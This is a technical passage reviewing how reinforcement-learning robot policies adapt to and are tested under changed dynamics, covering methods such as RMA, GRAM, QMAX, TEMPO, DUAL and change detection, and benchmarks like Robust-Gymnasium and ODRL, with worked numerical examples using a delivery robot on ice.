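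The length of the history determines how quickly old evidence drops out. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses a history of about two seconds. After a robot has spent 0.3 seconds on ice, ice accounts for 60 per cent of a half-second history but only 15 per cent of a two-second one. But the longer history is better for detecting properties that take time to show.

### One estimate or several possibilities

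Both methods give the policy a point estimate (a single best guess) instead of a belief. Suppose the delivery robot has been rolling at a steady 2 m/s, and its movements fit a friction coefficient of 0.2 (ice) and one of 0.8 (dry asphalt) equally well. A network trained to minimise squared error will output the average, 0.5. The robot then allows 0.41 metres to stop, but on ice it needs 1.02. A policy with a belief could slow the robot early, or tap the brakes to find out which surface the robot is on.

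An RMA policy has little reason to learn actions that only gather information, such as tapping the brakes to test a road's grip, because the encoder gave it the relevant properties of the environment throughout training.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, correct the estimate against the results of the robot's actions. Their method, SCOUT, gives the same vector $q$ to a policy and to a model $f$ that predicts what an action will do. After an attempt, the robot keeps all network weights fixed and changes only $q$, in small steps that reduce the prediction error:

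$$q \leftarrow q - \eta\, \nabla_q\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| f(q, a_t, o_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2,$$

where $E$ encodes the observed result and $\eta$ is the step size. If a robot arm lifts a bar and one end droops, the error carries information about where the bar's centre of mass lies, and the arm can grip nearer that end next time. A reward of zero for a failed lift would not indicate which way to move.

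SCOUT's policy learned by imitation, without rewards. On five simulated tasks that required trial and error, a policy trained with CQL needed on average about 3.2 times as many attempts as SCOUT's. Li and colleagues call $q$ a belief, although it contains no explicit weights for rival explanations.

### Properties outside the training range

An estimator outputs a value even in conditions unlike those it was trained on, and sometimes that value is still useful. RMA was trained with loads of up to 6 kg, but the real robot often carried 12 kg, its own body weight. Yu, Tan and colleagues trained a policy to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, using poles of up to 0.8 metres, then tested it with poles of up to 1.4 metres. The policy did significantly better with the estimator's values than with the true ones. They suggest that the estimator had learned to vary its output over time, in effect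 switching between behaviours the policy already had.

Adaptive policies can't be relied on outside the conditions they were trained on. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained an adaptive policy, similar to RMA, with up to 3 kg of mass added to the robot. The real robot failed in all five trials when it carried 9 kg on its back.

Their own method, GRAM, falls back on a robust mode when the estimate looks unreliable. It feeds random numbers into part of the adaptation module to produce eight estimates instead of one. The module has learned to give similar estimates for familiar histories, so a wide spread suggests an unfamiliar one. The policy receives

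$$\hat z = (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{rob}} + \alpha\, \bar z, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\beta \max(0,\; v-\delta)},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average estimate and $v$ its total variance. The code $z_{\text{rob}}$, a vector of zeros, stands for the robust mode, in which the policy trained against an adversary that pushed the robot around. The team set $\delta$ at the 90th percentile of the variance in normal conditions, so below that level $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy uses the average estimate. They chose $\beta$ so that $\alpha$ falls to 0.01 at the 99th percentile.

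The scores below, from simulation, measure how well the robot followed speed commands, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Conditions | GRAM | Adaptive only | Robust only | GRAM's training, no fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Moderately different | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Very different | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

GRAM performs nearly as well as the better specialist at both extremes. But the last column suggests that most of its advantage over the adaptive policy comes from mixing the two kinds of training, and little from detecting unreliable estimates during the run.

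On the real robot, GRAM completed all 15 trials with a heavy load, a slippery surface or a ramp onto foam, compared with 12 for the robust policy and 2 for the adaptive one. Many of the adaptive policy's failures happened just as the ground changed, such as on the first step onto the foam. The team did not test the version without a fallback on the real robot.

### QMAX: adjusting the policy with a frozen critic

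If no setting of the estimate produces good behaviour, the policy itself has to change. A deployed robot usually has no reward signal to learn from, but its training produced a critic, the Q-function that guided the policy. Engineers often discard the critic before deployment. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) keep the critic and use its predictions in place of rewards.

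Their baseline method, QMAX, repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts and stores each observation in a memory that holds the latest 16,000.
2. Every 128 steps, it draws about 2,000 of them at random.
3. For each one, the policy computes the action it would take now, and the critic estimates that action's value.
4. A single small update changes the policy's parameters to raise the average of those values.

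The update reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} Q(o_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)),$$

where $B$ is the number of observations drawn and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The critic stays frozen. At 50 decisions a second, the rate of the real robot in these tests, the first update would come after 40 seconds and later ones about every 2.6 seconds. QMAX therefore can't prevent a fall in the first moments on ice, which RMA sometimes can.

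QMAX becomes unstable under severe shifts because the critic is then out of distribution too. A critic trained on flat ground may badly overestimate the value of some actions on rocks, and QMAX moves the policy towards the actions with the highest critic values. Offline Q-learning has the same flaw, and the robot records no rewards that could correct the critic.

Penalising the policy for departing from its original behaviour made QMAX perform worse in a separate comparison by Alfarra and colleagues, in which the robot had a 4 kg weight on one calf. The reward fell steadily as the penalty grew, from 16.8 with no penalty to 15.6 with the strongest one.

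### TEMPO: entropy and a selective memory

Their improved method, TEMPO, makes two changes. It requires a critic that predicts a probability distribution $Z$ over returns instead of a single number, and it adds the entropy of that distribution to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[Q(o_i,a_i) + \lambda\, H\big(Z(o_i,a_i)\big)\Big], \qquad a_i = \pi_\theta(o_i).$$

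With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting in the tests, an action with an expected return of 10 and an entropy of 0.2 scores 10.1. An action with an expected return of 9.9 and an entropy of 0.8 scores 10.3, so TEMPO ranks it higher. MOPO instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The argument for TEMPO's bonus is that a critic's high confidence outside its training data is often misplaced, and acting on it leads to brittle behaviour. The bonus doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from ordinary randomness in returns.

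The second change is to the memory. TEMPO gives each observation a score of $1/(Q+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, so situations with the lowest predicted value, such as the middle of a stumble, score highest. It keeps the highest-scoring observations and draws them more often for updates. If the memory held three observations with values of 2, 5 and 10, their scores would be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. TEMPO subtracts the lowest score from each, so it would draw the first about 80 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent and the third almost never.

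Alfarra and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground without domain randomisation, then tested it on slippery ground, on rocky ground, and with weights on its calf or torso. It earned a reward of 25.6 in its training conditions. The table gives some of its rewards in the altered conditions.

| Change | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg on calf | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
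| 5 kg on torso | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| 7.5 kg on torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Rocks up to 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| 5 kg on torso and rocks up to 6 cm | 7.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 |

TEMPO did best in every row, but recovered only about a quarter to a half of the reward lost to the change. The memory contributed more than the entropy bonus. On six of the single changes tested, adding the memory to QMAX raised the reward by 1.0 to 2.3, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 for the bonus. Two older methods, Tent and OPEX, failed on rocky ground. Tent comes from image classification and adjusts a network to make its outputs more confident, and OPEX comes from offline reinforcement learning.

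TEMPO also improved an RMA policy under conditions well outside its training range, such as carrying 5 to 10 kg on the torso after training with at most 1 kg. When the team made the conditions steadily harder and then restored flat ground, the adapted policy immediately did as well as the original, so the updates had not overwritten its normal gait.

On a real robot with weights on two calves, four minutes of adaptation with TEMPO raised the average score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. The team reports no score for the robot without the weights, so it is unknown how much of the lost performance TEMPO recovered.

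### Continued learning with wider exploration

When the robot can measure its rewards, it can keep learning properly. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUAL, which starts from a diffusion model that removes noise in stages to generate whole sequences of states and actions like those in the logs. DUAL condenses this model into a policy that needs only one denoising stage and a model that predicts the next state. The policy then trains online for a million steps.

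During online training, DUAL draws each action from a normal distribution whose variance grows when the last prediction was wrong:

$$a_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(s_t),\; \sigma^2(s_t) + \lambda\,|\hat s_t - s_t|\big).$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the state the model predicted from the previous state and action, and $s_t$ is the state that followed. The term $\sigma^2$ already includes disagreement among several versions of the policy, drawn from an approximate posterior over its parameters. The last term is the shift-awareness term. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a prediction error of 0.05 gives the action a standard deviation of 0.21. If ice raises the error to 0.6, the standard deviation rises to 0.32, and the policy tries a wider range of actions.

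On a simulated hopper whose friction differed from that in the logs, DUAL scored 48.0 with this term and 35.1 without it. When the dynamics were unchanged, the scores were 88.2 and 87.3. The term therefore helped mainly when friction had changed, as intended, although this is one task with five training runs. On four other tasks with altered friction, gravity or body shape, DUAL averaged 62.6, compared with 57.5 for the next best method using the same type of critic.

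*Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers the change from recent history, as RMA does, during online training. It reports some success with dynamics outside its training range.

In unfamiliar conditions, GRAM becomes more cautious, while DUAL varies its actions more. This variety helps over a million steps in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but a delivery robot that steered more randomly as soon as it hit ice would be dangerous. DUAL's prediction error also includes chance, so on wet leaves, where a robot slips on half its crossings, DUAL would keep exploring long after there was nothing left to learn.

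### Detecting a change partway through a run

If conditions change during a drive, the robot has to discount what it learned before the change. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) argues that many methods adapt slowly because they infer the conditions from the whole episode. After ten minutes on asphalt and ten seconds on ice, less than 2 per cent of the evidence such a method uses comes from the ice.

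Change detection finds the point at which old evidence stops being valid. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use the CUSUM rule, as one version of DEXTER does, but with evidence that compares two models of the environment:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_0(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}\right).$$

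The old conditions are $p_0$ and the new ones $p_1$. The logarithm is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards. An alarm at $W > |\log \alpha|$ keeps the rate of false alarms to at most $\alpha$ per step, and the worst expected delay is then approximately

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}.$$

The denominator is the average evidence per step after the change. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, no other rule with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

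If the delivery robot brakes from 1 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, each step of braking removes 0.2 m/s on asphalt but only 0.02 m/s on black ice. If the measured speed varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, each step on ice provides $0.18^2/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 1.62$ units of evidence. Allowing one false alarm in 10,000 steps sets the threshold at 9.2, so the alarm comes after about six steps, or 0.6 seconds. By then the robot has slid about 0.56 metres, whereas on asphalt it would have stopped in 0.25 metres.

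Worn brakes that remove 0.1 m/s per step are harder to detect. Each step of braking provides 0.5 units of evidence, so the alarm needs about 18 steps, which is nearly two complete stops. Steps without braking provide no evidence about the brakes, so on a clear road the fault could go undetected for several minutes.

The calculation assumes that the robot already has a model of the new conditions. MBCD, the method of Alegre and colleagues, builds a library of models and policies over time. If the ice resembles an earlier patch, the robot can load the policy it learned there as soon as it detects the change. If the conditions are new, it has to learn a policy for them, which will usually take far longer than detecting the change.

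### When the change corrupts the signal

All of these methods assess the new conditions using networks or sensors that the change may also have affected. QMAX and TEMPO are the most vulnerable to this problem. If a knock tilted the sensor that measures which way is down, the critic would receive the same false reading as the policy. It would then value a leaning posture as if it were upright, and the updates would train the robot to lean. TEMPO's entropy bonus guards against overconfidence but not against a consistent error like this, and its memory ranks observations with the same critic.

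Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the critic must stay reasonably informative. It evidently did in their tests, perhaps because a stumble is bad on any surface. They list degraded sensors among the reasons for adapting, but all four shifts they tested changed the robot's body or the ground.

Methods based on prediction error have a better defence, because they compare the prediction with an observation from the new environment. If ice makes SCOUT's model wrong, the error shows it. This works only while the sensors are reliable. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), which continues to train a planner's world model after a change in dynamics, explicitly assumes that the way states produce observations stays the same. If that assumption fails, a tilted camera can be mistaken for a robot that drifts to one side. Li and colleagues criticise an older method, PAD, for the opposite mistake of adjusting how its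 network interprets images when the physics has changed.

GRAM enters its robust mode when its estimates disagree, so it doesn't need to identify what changed. However, all eight estimates come from one network and, like the models in an ensemble, may agree on a wrong answer. In that case the robot never enters its robust mode.

DUAL and MBCD learn from rewards received after the change, which is the most direct check on whether an adjustment has helped. Outside a simulator, that check depends on measuring the rewards correctly. A delivery robot whose camera has been tilted by a knock can still confirm that a customer has collected the food, but it may miscount close passes because it uses that camera to count them.

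## How reliability under shift is tested

A good test score is evidence of how a delivery robot will perform on ice only if the test included ice or a similar change and nobody used the test runs to tune the policy. Many standard tests in offline reinforcement learning fail one of these conditions.

### Testing where the data came from

D4RL and NeoRL test a policy in the same simulated environment that produced its data. This can expose problems caused by gaps in the data, but not a weakness to changed friction, gravity or sensors, so a policy could rank first on every dataset and still fail when the ground is more slippery.

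Ni, Jain and colleagues note that offline benchmarks cover camera images, sparse rewards, randomness and safety, but rarely measure whether a policy improves through interaction after training. They name two exceptions, a benchmark for changed dynamics and a benchmark for new situations such as unseen game levels.

### Tuning on the test environment

Researchers usually choose the settings for most methods by trying several and keeping the best. For NEUBAY, Ni, Derman and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset, the learning rate of the memory network and the share of real data in training, and judged the candidates by their performance in the true environment. They add that the methods they compared it with follow the same practice.

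Because everyone does it, the practice need not favour one method over another, but it can inflate all the scores. Suppose eight settings each have a true score of 70, and their measured scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 5. The highest measured score will be about 77 on average.

A bigger problem than inflated scores is that a delivery company tuning a policy for ice in this way would need trial runs on ice before the first frost. Ni, Derman and colleagues want to replace the practice with offline policy selection, which chooses among trained policies without test runs, and they suggest trying out the candidates inside the learned models. That could work for coverage gaps, but if none of the models includes worn brakes, the simulated runs can't show which setting copes best with them.

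YRC-Bench, the benchmark on asking an expert for help, set thresholds using only the training tasks, which is closer to the situation a deployer faces.

### Changing one component at a time

Wibowo and colleagues tested each of the five components in their taxonomy separately. They used a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target, and the agent saw only the cells around it. They trained three standard algorithms: DQN (deep Q-learning), and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. After 250 episodes they changed one component and continued training for another 150. They repeated everything five times.

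To summarise how an algorithm coped, they defined a shift adaptation score (SAS). Let $Z$ be the success rate, between 0 and 1. $Z_{\text{pre}}$ is its average over the 50 episodes before the change and $Z_{\text{post}}$ its average over the $H = 150$ episodes after it. The two combine into

$$F = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\left(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}\right),$$

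and the score is

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{FE}}{1 + D}, \qquad D = (1 - E)(1 - R)\,\frac{T}{H}.$$

$E$ is the success rate at the last episode, and $R$ is how far that rate has risen from its lowest point. $D$ penalizes slow recovery and depends on $T$, the number of episodes from the change until the success rate has passed its lowest point and reached 0.9. $T$ is zero if the algorithm needs no recovery and 150 if it never recovers.

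When the agent's field of view shifted by one cell, DQN's success rate fell from 0.958 to an average of 0.440. It rose from a low of 0.168 to 0.612 at the end, so $R$ is 0.444. Recovery took 127.6 episodes on average, and the average $F$ was 0.644. The numerator is $\sqrt{0.644 \times 0.612} = 0.628$, the denominator is $1 + 0.851 \times 0.556 \times 0.388 = 1.184$, and the score is 0.530.

| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
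|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 0.449 | **0.716** | 0.569 |
| Observations | 0.530 | 0.578 | **0.733** |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | **0.777** |
| Transition dynamics | **0.837** | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Rewards | **0.657** | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Whether DQN or PPO appears to adapt far better depends on which shift is tested: DQN does with moving obstacles, the change in dynamics, and PPO does with the shifted view. The three algorithms' averages over all five rows of the table are close, at 0.65, 0.62 and 0.60. Several of the gaps in the table are small compared with the variation between runs, but the reversal between DQN and PPO is large.

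The score can reward a deeper fall in success rate, which is a safety flaw. Suppose two policies both have an $F$ and an $E$ of 0.6, and neither gets back to 0.9. If the first policy's success rate never drops below 0.5, it scores 0.44. If the second's drops briefly to 0.1, it scores 0.50, because its larger rebound raises the score. On a street, accidents would happen during that brief drop. Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting the score's components alongside it, and a deployer should look first at the lowest success rate.

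They also measure how much the success rate drops immediately after a change. These drops are small because the success rate at each episode is an average over the latest 50, and a single failure can lower it by at most 0.02. The largest average drop is 0.020, for DQN after its starting position moved, which means that DQN failed its first episode after the change in all five runs.

The three algorithms recovered by training for 150 more episodes. None is a conservative offline method, and none maintains a probability distribution over possible environments. The experiment shows that the kind of change affects how the algorithms rank, but it doesn't show how a policy that adapts within one episode would compare with a cautious one.

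Rankings also reverse on larger tasks. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that changes what a policy sees. Two methods for learning from images, SGQN and PIE-G, succeeded at robot-hand tasks 89 and 86 per cent of the time in training. Under a severe change of colours, SGQN fell to 32 per cent and PIE-G only to 60. Under a severe change of camera position, SGQN fell to 51 per cent and PIE-G to 16. (The training figures are approximate, because the team read them off published graphs.)

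The same work classifies the tests in 11 studies of robustness and adaptation, including DiAMetR. Seven changed the initial states, seven changed the dynamics and one changed the rewards. None changed the observation mechanism or the policy's implementation, so none covered a tilted camera or a network compressed for a cheaper chip. These studies are an illustrative selection, and RL-ViGen does move the camera. But a claim that a method is "robust to distributional shift" will often be based on tests of only one or two of the five components.

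### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, from robot walking to kitchen chores, that can disturb every stage of an agent's interaction with its environment. Researchers can alter the state or reward the agent observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

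The table gives returns for PPO on the simulated cheetah, as Wibowo and colleagues report them. Without any noise, the return was 5,751.

| Where the noise was | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, during the test only | 901 | 616 |
| Actions, during the test only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Noise in the observations removed most of the policy's performance, while noise in the actions reduced it by a third to a half. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, since noise of the same size may be more severe in one place than in the other. The last row differs from the others because the policy trained with noisy rewards and then ran without noise, so it doesn't show what happens when rewards change after deployment.

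Tests with random noise can also underestimate how much misleading observations harm a policy. In another experiment, a language model received the task, the current state and the reward, and chose misleading observations within a fixed range. These reduced PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range did.

The benchmark allows disturbances during both training and testing, or during testing only. The testing-only setting is the relevant one for a robot that first meets ice after deployment, but the main experiments on robust algorithms also included disturbances in training. Even so, the robust algorithm OMPO lost much of its performance when gravity and wind kept changing. Gu and colleagues conclude that current algorithms often fall short on difficult tasks, even with a disturbance at only one stage. They did not test conservative offline methods such as CQL.

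### A little data from the changed environment

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives methods plenty of data from a source environment and a little from a changed version, the target, and scores them only on their performance in the target. The 122 target tasks include robots with altered friction, gravity, joints or limbs; mazes with a new layout; and a robot hand with stiff or shortened fingers. Friction and gravity range from one-tenth to five times their original values.

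In the main comparison, each method had a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target. No method did well on every task. PAR, which lowers the reward for source data that doesn't fit the target, performed best on walking and running but failed with the robot hand and in the mazes, where no method achieved a meaningful return. A standard algorithm trained on both sets of data together, without adjusting for the shift, did surprisingly well on many tasks.

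The size of a change was a poor guide to its difficulty. Nearly every method did well with a four-legged robot whose ankles could hardly turn, although the benchmark classes this as a hard shift. Expert data from the source did not always lead to better results in the target. With expert source data, methods that added CQL's penalty could beat methods that imitated the data.

Lyu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between how well a policy did in the source environment and how well it did in the target. One method was strong in the target and weak in the source, and two others showed the reverse. This makes the tuning problem worse, because a company that picks its policy by performance in the source may pick the wrong one for the target, and it has no test runs there to correct the choice.

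Even the small amount of target data is a lot for a robot on a street. At ten decisions a second, 100,000 steps is nearly three hours of driving in the new conditions. With a fixed target dataset, the walking robots and the robot hand had 5,000 steps, or about eight minutes. Either amount suits a company that can send one robot out to collect data after a change, but a robot halfway across an icy road has to act on a few seconds of data. The benchmark is also entirely simulated, and each task involves only one kind of change, whereas a robot in winter faces ice, darkness and weak batteries at the same time.

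### New levels of the same game

The other exception that Ni, Jain and colleagues name is the generalisation benchmark of Mediratta and colleagues (2024), which tests offline policies in two settings. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a written instruction specifies what is new about the task. In the Procgen video games, the policy gets no such instruction and has to cope with an unfamiliar level using only what it sees. The delivery robot's situation is more like Procgen, because it will not be told that its brakes have worn.

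*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses a similar design. For each Procgen game, its dataset contains a million steps of mixed random, mediocre and expert play from 200 levels, and the test uses other levels. The games were chosen partly because earlier offline methods had done badly on them, so the scores can't be taken to represent Procgen as a whole.

Results on new levels can depend on how the test chooses actions, which papers seldom discuss. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and a test can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on 200 levels of each of eight games and tested the same networks both ways on 100 new levels. The table compares the results for four of the games with those of a player that presses buttons at random.

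| Game | Random play | Action drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same policy was either five times as good as random play or worse than it. Keshari suggests that a policy that always takes its most probable action may repeat a failing route forever, while random play would eventually reach the goal, although the experiments did not isolate this cause. Similarly, in the corridor example from the theory of adaptive policies, an agent without a memory may never reach the exit unless it moves partly at random. A memoryless policy should therefore be allowed to draw its actions at random when it is compared with an adaptive one. Otherwise, the comparison may attribute to memory a success that random actions would also have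 produced.

Keshari also examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on new levels, and all eleven drew actions at random for this type of policy, but in nine of those the testing code never made that choice explicitly.

The Heist row shows why it helps to include random play. With three times as much training, the policy's return on the training levels rose to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but its return on new levels did not improve. Reporting only the difference between training and new levels would hide that the policy had learned nothing measurable that carried over to new levels. These policies were trained online with a modest budget, so the numbers don't transfer to offline methods, but any policy that outputs probabilities requires a choice of action rule.

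### Scoring several episodes together

A single episode gives an adaptive policy little time to benefit from what it learns. Ni, Jain and colleagues propose scoring the total return over $K$ episodes in the same environment:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_K\right].$$

Here $G_k$ is the discounted return of episode $k$, and the average is over a range of test environments and the chance events within each. The policy may remember earlier episodes. Some environments should match the training data and others should differ from it, with varying amounts of information available about the difference. Good actions should be rare in some datasets and missing from others.

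Suppose a fixed policy earns 8 on every drive, while an adaptive one earns 5, 7 and 9 on its first three drives and 10 on each drive after that. With $K=1$, the fixed policy wins by 8 to 5. With $K=5$, the adaptive policy wins by 41 to 40, and with $K=20$ by 191 to 160. The choice of $K$ can decide which policy wins, so there is good reason to follow the proposal's advice and publish the return of each episode as well as the total.

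The discount restarts with each episode, so the twentieth drive counts as much as the first. That is sensible if early mistakes only waste time. But in a simulator, a robot wrecked in the first episode starts the second undamaged. A test for real deployment would have to give a wrecked robot zero for all its remaining episodes; otherwise the total score will favour policies that experiment too freely.

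### What an average can hide

Most of the benchmarks above report average returns, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose policy A earns 10 on every drive, while policy B earns 12 on 999 drives out of 1,000 but hits someone on the other, for a reward of −1,000. B scores higher on average, with 10.99 to A's 10. Over the worst 1 per cent of drives, however, A still averages 10 and B averages −89. The average over the worst cases is the CVaR that risk-averse methods use as an objective. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR and worst-case performance as alternative measures, but mostly report ordinary returns.

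Changing the measure doesn't help if the disaster never occurs during the test. Ni, Derman and colleagues trained NEUBAY six times on each D4RL walking and running dataset and tested each result on 20 episodes, for a total of 120 episodes per dataset. That is plenty for estimating an average, but a test of that length would miss an accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per episode about 89 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without an accident. The count starts again when the environment changes, because driving on dry streets provides little evidence about the accident rate on ice.

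### Comparing approaches on a real robot

Queeney and colleagues tested GRAM on real hardware alongside an adaptive policy and a robust policy. The comparison is close to direct because all three policies faced the same loads and surfaces. Out of 15 trials each, the adaptive policy completed 2, the robust policy 12 and GRAM 15.

The adaptive policy failed too often for chance to explain it, but the difference between GRAM and the robust policy is much less certain. If those two were equally reliable, all three failures in their 30 combined trials would fall to the robust policy about 11 per cent of the time. GRAM's record of no failures is also compatible with a failure rate as high as 18 per cent. The comparison did not include a conservative offline policy, and all three policies came from one team's simulator.

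Ni, Derman and colleagues compared their adaptive agents with versions that were identical except for an added uncertainty penalty, in both the bandit and the larger benchmark tasks. These tests were all simulated, so a bad choice damaged nothing. A comparable trial with delivery robots would be expensive. A company would need about 430 icy crossings with each policy to distinguish reliably between one that fails 10 per cent of the time and one that fails 5 per cent of the time, and roughly 65 of the 860 crossings would end in failure.
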